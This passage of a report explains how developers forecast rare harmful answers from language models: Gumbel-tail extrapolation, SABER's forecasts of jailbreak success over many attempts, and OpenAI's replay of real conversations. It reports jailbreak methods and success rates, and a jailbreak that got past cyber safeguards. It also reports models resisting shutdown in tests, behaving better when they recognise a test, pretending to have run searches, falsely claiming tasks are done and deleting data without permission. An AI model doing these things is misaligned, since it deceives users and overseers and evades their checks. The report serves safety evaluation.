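2. Convert each estimate to a score, −log(−log p(x)), which rises with p(x).
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
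4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to a share of one in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use.
5. Convert the score at that point back to a probability.

Scores can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so the extended line never forecasts a probability above 1.

Suppose one query in 100 has a p(x) of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a p(x) of at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, with a tenfold increase in the number of queries. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase also shrinks the exponent by a third, to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 (a p(x) of 0.2%) and 1.78 for one in 100,000 (1.7%). A test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably find no harm, but a service with 100,000 queries is forecast to receive one that produces harm about once in 60 tries.

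The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values approach one of three standard shapes. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, is almost straight on this plot, so the researchers call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. They give only an informal argument for why p(x) should follow this shape, by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training.

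The line directly forecasts worst-query risk, which is the highest p(x) among n queries. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries gets one answer. To forecast it, the researchers also draw n values of p(x) at random, using the measured values for most of the distribution and the line for the part beyond the test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each question. The researchers split these into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, used the small sets to forecast the worst-query risk in the large ones, and compared the forecasts with the actual risk.

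Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of worst-query forecasts were that close, but the average error across all worst-query forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of a thousand on average.

A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. When forecasting aggregate risk from 1,000 queries to between 10,000 and 500,000, the Gumbel-tail method had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

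Most of these forecasts used proxies for p(x), because sampling enough answers to measure it for so many queries would have taken too much computation. A model can compute these proxies without writing an answer. One was the probability of a fixed sentence containing a key fact, and another was the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the words before it. A model can state the same fact in many ways, so the fixed sentence is much less likely than a harmful answer in general. The single-word measure applies only to an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer.

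In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test was off by a factor of 3. In some cases no test query had a p(x) above one half but a deployment query did, and the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. Such a warning is useful because a majority vote makes harm more likely when p(x) is above one half. But a few hundred answers per query cannot measure a p(x) far below 1%, so this experiment provides little evidence about the rarest harms.

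The method also worked on inputs that nobody had designed to cause harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job in a field such as sales or medicine. The researchers forecast how likely the worst of these prompts would make the model to choose a misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown, in a multiple-choice question. The forecasts missed by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned option more likely than not. In those cases, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline.

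### Kinds of query that the test missed

The forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight beyond the test and the test includes the kinds of query that turn out worst. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst prompt's score for all eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

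They divide the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise, because a line fitted to only ten points is inexact, and this tends to make forecasts too high. The second is curvature, which can push the forecast in either direction. The third arises when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of query that the test lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts used a much stronger kind of attack than the rest. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, so the line described only the weaker attacks, while a deployment set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

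Jones and colleagues may have got more favourable results because a small test in their study probably resembled the large set closely. Their queries for each question all came from one model following one set of instructions, whereas real traffic comes from millions of people with different purposes.

Forecasts get even worse when the mix of queries changes between testing and deployment. When Schwarzer and Niekum took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. Jones and colleagues assume the two mixes are the same. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it.

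Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst scores stay close to the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. However, a model might learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer. To check for this, they sampled longer answers from a larger model and found no leaks in 8,064 answers after the training, compared with 388 before.

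### The same request in other words

A test set can also be unrepresentative because it contains only one wording of each request. Angell and colleagues found that rewording had a large effect on other models besides Llama 3.1 8B. For the same request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the estimated p(x) from 2 in 10,000 to 45% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4. A test with one wording per request could therefore make a vote look far more effective than it would be with real users, who word the same request differently.

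Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the risk of queries outside the test. Let F(t) be the share of test queries whose p(x) is at most t. If new queries come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one of n of them has a p(x) above t is

1 − F(t)^n.

If 1% of test queries are above the threshold, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. In a test of this kind of forecast on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, predictions from a random 30% closely matched the results for the other 70%.

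This was a fairly easy test. Each request had 25 rewordings, and a random split almost always puts some of them on each side. The test therefore shows that the estimates can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, but it doesn't show that they can do so for new requests. The formula also does not extrapolate. If none of the roughly 2,318 test queries exceeds a threshold, it gives zero risk for any number of new queries. The true share above the threshold could still be as high as 0.13%, in which case the 5,400 other queries would almost certainly include some. The Gumbel-tail method does extrapolate, but only by assuming that the line continues. It could use these estimates of p(x), which Angell and colleagues suggest as a replacement for the fixed-sentence proxy.

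### More attempts on each request

For a single request, the chance of success per attempt determines the chance after any number of independent attempts. For a whole set of requests, the success rate at one number of attempts is not enough to predict the rate at another. Suppose attackers succeed on 60% of requests within 100 attempts. What happens at 1,000 depends on how the chances vary between requests:

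| Chance of success per attempt | Success within 100 attempts | Success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% for every request | 60% | 99.99% |
| Varies smoothly, with some requests very hard | 60% | 84% |
| Certain for 60% of requests, zero for the rest | 60% | 60% |

Feng and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Rochester, developed a method called SABER for the middle case. They assume that success chances across requests follow a Beta distribution, a distribution between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The density at a success chance θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1).

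A request with success chance θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests on which the attacker still has no success, and for large N that share is approximately

C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The power law arises because the requests that survive N attempts are mostly those with a success chance below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of such requests is proportional to N^(−α). A larger α means fewer very hard requests, so the attacker's success rate approaches 100% faster.

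The version of SABER that usually worked best starts from the measured success rate at a small number of attempts, n, which removes the need to know C:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

With 60% success at 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. For 10,000 attempts, it is about 94%. With α = 0.2, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would be about 75%.

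To estimate α and β, the researchers count the successes among n attempts on each request and find the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. This accounts for the possibility that a request with no successes in 100 attempts still has a small chance of success. Their simulations suggest that a tester limited to 10,000 attempts estimates α best by making about ten on each of 1,000 requests, rather than hundreds on a few.

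### How well SABER predicted attacks

Feng and colleagues tested three automated attacks on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, using 159 harmful requests and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts on each request to establish the true success rates, then forecast the rate at 1,000 attempts from samples of 100. Across the twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the individual results average to 1.66, the figure in the abstract.)

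The baseline treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it forecasts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. In the example with 60% success at 100 attempts, it would forecast 60% for any larger number of attempts. SABER does improve on this baseline, but a better comparison would be another method that also allows for unseen successes.

SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations, too high in two and exact in one. Its largest error was for an attack that randomly alters the letters of a request to GPT-4.1 mini, where it forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

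The same attack shows why success on one attempt is a poor guide to risk. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, it did worse than a model trained to write text that gets around refusals. By 15 attempts it was ahead, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. The fitted α was 0.37 for the random alterations and 0.16 for the trained model, whose attack evidently worked quickly on some requests and hardly ever on others.

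The formula can also be solved for the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. In three cases, the researchers used 200 attempts per request to forecast how many it would take to succeed on 95% of requests. The forecasts were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations, and the main test only went from 100 attempts to 1,000.

### Where the power law bends

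In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) extended the test to 10,000 attempts and argues that no fixed power law holds. The experiment sent two small Qwen models randomly altered versions of 400 harmful requests. The exponent that corresponds to α rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. If so, a forecast that keeps the exponent fixed would underestimate attackers, which may be why SABER's errors tend to be underestimates.

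In forecasts from at most 100 attempts, SABER misestimated the share of requests still unbroken by a factor of 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other. Biroli's formula, which replaces the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard requests, was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both. The success rates depend heavily on the judge. People who read a sample of the answers that the main judge had flagged for one model found only 14% harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. Biroli's formula still forecast better than SABER with the stricter judge's labels.

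The number of requests in the test set limits the forecast. Once attackers have succeeded on all but the hardest request, the rest of the curve depends on that request alone, and the share of requests they have yet to break falls exponentially. Biroli argues that an exponential phase in earlier results came from small test sets rather than from the models.

Another possibility is that some requests can never succeed, perhaps because a filter always blocks them. A Beta distribution gives every request some chance, so it forecasts that attackers will eventually succeed on all of them. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found this unrealistic for its data, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while many never succeeded in 100. A single Beta distribution could not fit both groups, so the paper added a separate group with zero chance of success. Feng and colleagues describe the same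 extension. If 20% of requests in the example were unbreakable and α stayed at 0.4 for the others, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would fall from 84% to 72%, and more attempts could never raise it above 80%.

A hundred attempts per request cannot distinguish an unbreakable request from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt. In the original tests, the Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit check in nine of twelve cases. However, that check mostly measures fit for success chances large enough to appear in the sample, and the forecast depends on smaller ones.

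All these methods assume that attempts on a request are independent. A person who reads each refusal and adjusts the next message may succeed much sooner than the formula predicts, while a provider that blocks suspicious accounts may make later attempts harder. Biroli excludes attacks that improve from one attempt to the next, and Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt.

### Why the forecasts need p(x) for each query

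A developer may have only summary results from an earlier test, such as an average harm rate. An exact average would be enough to calculate the aggregate risk, but a small test usually measures a rate of zero when harm is rare. Even an exact average would not determine the worst-query risk or the success rate after many attempts, because both depend on how p(x) varies across queries.

Majority labels remove even more information. The Gumbel-tail method relies on how quickly the highest values grow, and if every label is "safe", there are no values to fit.

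If the product uses best-of-n, the developer needs to know p_A(x), the probability that the delivered answer is harmful, for each query x. The developer cannot estimate this from one delivered answer per query, and cannot calculate it from p(x) alone because it also depends on the scorer.

For a majority vote, the developer can forecast p(x) and then apply the voting formula. The table does this for the earlier example, in which the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The last row uses the number of prompts that ChatGPT received each day in July 2025:

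| Number of queries | Forecast p(x) of the worst query | Its harm probability after a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.00001% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 0.0045% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 billion | 50% | 50% |

The vote gives almost complete protection on the worst of 10,000 queries but none on the worst of 2.5 billion. A small test could therefore suggest that voting removes nearly all harm, even though it would not help with some queries at full scale.

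The last row extends the line much further than anyone has tested it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to 2.5 billion spans more than six. If the one-in-1,000 value in the example were 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, the worst of 2.5 billion queries would have a p(x) of 19%, and the vote would reduce it to 5%. So small errors in the test can change the conclusion about whether voting works. Checks on realistic traffic also have trouble in this range. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose resolution when events are rare enough.

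SABER's success chances cannot go into the voting formula either, because each attempt uses a new version of the request. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of attempts. If every version has a 10% chance of producing harm, a vote of five answers reduces the success rate to 0.86%. If one version in ten always works and the others never do, the rate stays at 10%. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to draw several answers to each version. Biroli drew 300 answers to each of 100 versions of every request and found that the chance of a harmful answer varied between versions of the same request.

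## What deployed systems show

Any forecast from a small test relies on the test queries resembling real ones. OpenAI avoids much of this problem by testing new models on conversations that real users have already had. It published the method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026, with a comparison of its forecasts and the traffic after each release. The results are unusually direct evidence of how often a widely used chatbot gives harmful answers, but they cover only OpenAI's standard "Thinking" models, not the "pro" products that combine several samples.

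### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, then have a grading model count how often each known kind occurs.
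4. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real answers and compare the rates.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. A grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were misconduct, such as lying about using a tool.

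The researchers left out business and developer traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People planning something harmful might well prefer a temporary chat, so the actual rates across ChatGPT may be higher than reported.

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release. It revised them in April to reflect a more realistic simulation, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

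Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could look safer in a conventional test than it is in use.

### How close the forecasts came

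Across the three releases, the real rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts from past conversations, did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. With misconduct also counted, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

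Forecasting the exact rate is harder. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median of 1.5. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in answers per million:

| Kind of answer | Forecast | Measured after release | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 921 | 1,102 | 1.2 |
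| Harassment | 365 | 634 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 251 | 390 | 1.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 159 | 159 | 1.0 |
| Self-harm | 55 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Extremism | 13 | 46 | 3.5 |
| Fabricated facts | 1,272 | 3,223 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 17 | 352 | 21 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. It is fairly harmless, but a forecast 21 times too low would be serious for a more harmful behaviour. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low and 7 too high, and the four largest errors were all underestimates.

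To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that behaved differently. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

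A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so its main use is to warn a developer that a rate is about to change.

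### The lowest rate it can measure

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day, a harm at that rate would occur 12,500 times a day.

The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to define. The researchers assume that their search finds any new kind with at least ten examples in the data. With 700,000 conversations, they can rule out only new kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 answers. The search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but this was the only new kind to appear in the period, and it was fairly common.

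A simulation is likely to miss rare catastrophic failures. If one conversation in ten million leads to such a failure, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as importance sampling does for answers.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

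Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, so the team also tried WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

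Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Replaying old queries can also reveal new faults. GPT-5.1 hacked the calculator about as often in the replayed conversations as it did in real use, although the behaviour was new with that model.

Errors in the estimates were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misconduct connected with agents and tools, such as claiming to have finished a task, than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and few resemble the long tasks that people now give to agents.

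Sample size also limits what outsiders can see. A harm must occur about 30 times per million conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. Self-harm answers from GPT-5.4, at 37 per million, would be just above that threshold.

### From a percentage to a count

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs do not violate its harassment policy, which leaves 466 violations per million outputs. At that rate, all 2.5 billion daily prompts would produce about 1.2 million violations. The real number must be different, because Thinking models handle only part of the traffic and the estimate leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards.

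OpenAI expected the rate in real use to be lower for the second reason. After the release, however, the grader flagged 634 answers per million for harassment. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, because the team revised its simulation in between. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated a rate of 560 per million (0.056%), again before other safeguards.

These are rates for ordinary traffic. On OpenAI's set of difficult harassment prompts, GPT-5.4 gave an unacceptable answer 21% of the time, more than 300 times as often as in ordinary traffic. These prompts come from conversations that earlier models handled badly, so they show how a model behaves where p(x) is high.

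The grader also makes mistakes. GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse than GPT-5.4 on hateful content, but OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The rates don't show how serious the violations were, because a rude joke and a credible threat could both count as harassment.

The other safeguards mostly work by withholding answers. For cybersecurity, one model checks whether a conversation is about that subject, and a second model then judges the answer and blocks it if the risk is too high. Before the release of GPT-5.5, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent six hours developing a jailbreak that got past these defences on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

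### What OpenAI tests in its "pro" products

The pro setting of GPT-5 uses the same model as gpt-5-thinking but runs parallel computation for each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) calls gpt-5-thinking's safety results "strong proxies" for the pro setting and gives this as the reason for not repeating the tests. OpenAI made an exception for biology because gpt-5-thinking was already close to the company's threshold for high capability there, and parallel computation can raise scores.

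OpenAI kept the general rule for GPT-5.5 and again made exceptions. The separate Pro results that OpenAI describes all concern dangerous capabilities:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge for making biological weapons | Below the 80% expert baseline | 81.67% |
| Biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Attacking web applications | Slightly above earlier models | Slightly above earlier models |

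The first test has 60 questions, so Pro beat the expert baseline by one question. On the biochemistry test, GPT-5.4 had scored 30.97%. The new model scored 1.35 percentage points higher, and the parallel setting added another 6.94. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further only if a score rose by 30 points. Pro's rise was well short of that, but the standard model's score was still a poor proxy for Pro's on this test.

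GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks on a single attempt and 90.5% at least once in five attempts. A product that ran five attempts in parallel and could detect a working attack would succeed far more often than the model does on a single attempt. Success is often easy to detect in this field because an attack either gets into the system or fails.

In one cybersecurity assessment, OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra with up to 64 subagents, which are additional agents that work on parts of a task at the same time. The system found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. That version lacked some of the usual protections, but the system adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Like the Pro tests, this assessment measured what a combined system can do when someone asks it to cause harm, but it did not measure how often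 such a system gives ordinary users harmful answers.

### The dispute over missing tests

In March 2026, two outside researchers objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing any safety tests of it. The system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. The researchers thought Pro was probably the best system in the world for several risky tasks, including biological research, and said OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.2 Pro. They had noticed the problem by accident, when they ran an expensive biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the standard model and got surprisingly high scores.

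They later corrected parts of their criticism, acknowledging that they had not known about OpenAI's "strong proxies" explanation and that other people had made the same complaint about o3-pro and GPT-5. They also accepted that Pro was probably the standard model with extra machinery around it. They still wanted an independent team to test such products soon after release. Even in their original criticism, they thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI has other safeguards.

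OpenAI's published explanation is short. Observers have suggested a fuller argument. Anyone with access to the standard model can already ask it the same question many times and keep the best answer, so if that model is safe to release even to people who do this, a product that does it for them should be safe too.

This is a good argument about misuse, as long as the safety tests allow for many attempts. Some do, such as OpenAI's simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.5 passed a scenario if it succeeded in any of 16 trials. But the harassment rate of 466 per million counts one answer per query, so it doesn't measure what someone could get by trying repeatedly.

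The argument is weaker for ordinary users, who see only the answer Pro returns and don't search 16 answers for the worst one. If Pro picks one of 16 samples, the harassment rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to 16 × 466, or about 7,500 per million. Laboratory tests of selection have found both large reductions and large increases. If Pro instead writes a new answer based on several drafts, the rate could exceed that limit.

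The standard results would be a good proxy if the selection were unrelated to harm, or if nearly all the harm came from queries that produce it every time. OpenAI may have evidence that one of these conditions holds, but the published rates can't establish either, because they are averages that don't show how p(x) varies between queries.

### Comparing both modes on the same traffic

None of these published results compares harm with and without aggregation on the same traffic. Comparing harm rates between Pro users and others would not be enough, because people choose Pro for difficult work and probably send different queries. Comparing rates before and after a product adopts voting would also be unreliable. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week during one release than between releases, though changes to the models' standing instructions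 may explain some of this.

A developer could avoid both problems by replaying the same conversations in each mode. OpenAI already compares models this way. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI reports 73 cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. A developer could also randomly assign real users to one mode or the other. OpenAI reports that in early tests of this kind, flattery was 69% lower with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

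A moderate sample would be enough for common harms. Suppose aggregation halves a harassment rate of 466 per million. Replaying 100,000 conversations in each mode would produce about 47 harmful answers without aggregation and 23 with it, and a standard statistical test would detect this difference about 80% of the time. To detect a halving equally reliably, the developer would need about 1.3 million conversations in each mode for self-harm, at 37 per million, and about 47 million for a harm that occurs once in a million answers.

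A developer can test a vote over samples from one model without resampling every query. Suppose a replay of a million conversations, with one answer each, finds 466 harmful answers. The developer draws four more answers to just those 466 queries, which takes 1,864 samples instead of four million. A vote would fail on the queries where at least three of the five answers are harmful.

Counting each of those queries once would give too low a figure, because a query with three harmful answers out of five has only a three-in-five chance of showing one first. Each query with three harmful answers therefore counts as 5/3, each with four as 5/4, and each with five as 1. If there are 60, 40 and 100 of these queries, respectively, the vote delivers about 100 + 50 + 100 = 250 harmful answers per million, compared with 466 without it.

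A similar method works for best-of-16. The developer draws 15 more answers to each of the 466 queries, lets the scorer choose among all 16, and counts how often it picks the original harmful answer. Multiplying that count by 16 gives the number of harmful answers delivered per million queries, because the chosen answer is equally likely to be in any of the 16 positions. A scorer whose choices were unrelated to harm would pick the original about 29 times, leaving the rate at roughly 466 per million. If a scorer picked the original 58 times, best-of-16 would have doubled the harm rate.

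These shortcuts depend on the grader's accuracy. If it flags a harmless answer by mistake, the extra answers to that query will probably look harmless too, and the vote will seem to have removed a harm that never existed. But there are only 466 flagged answers, so people could read them all before sampling the extra answers.
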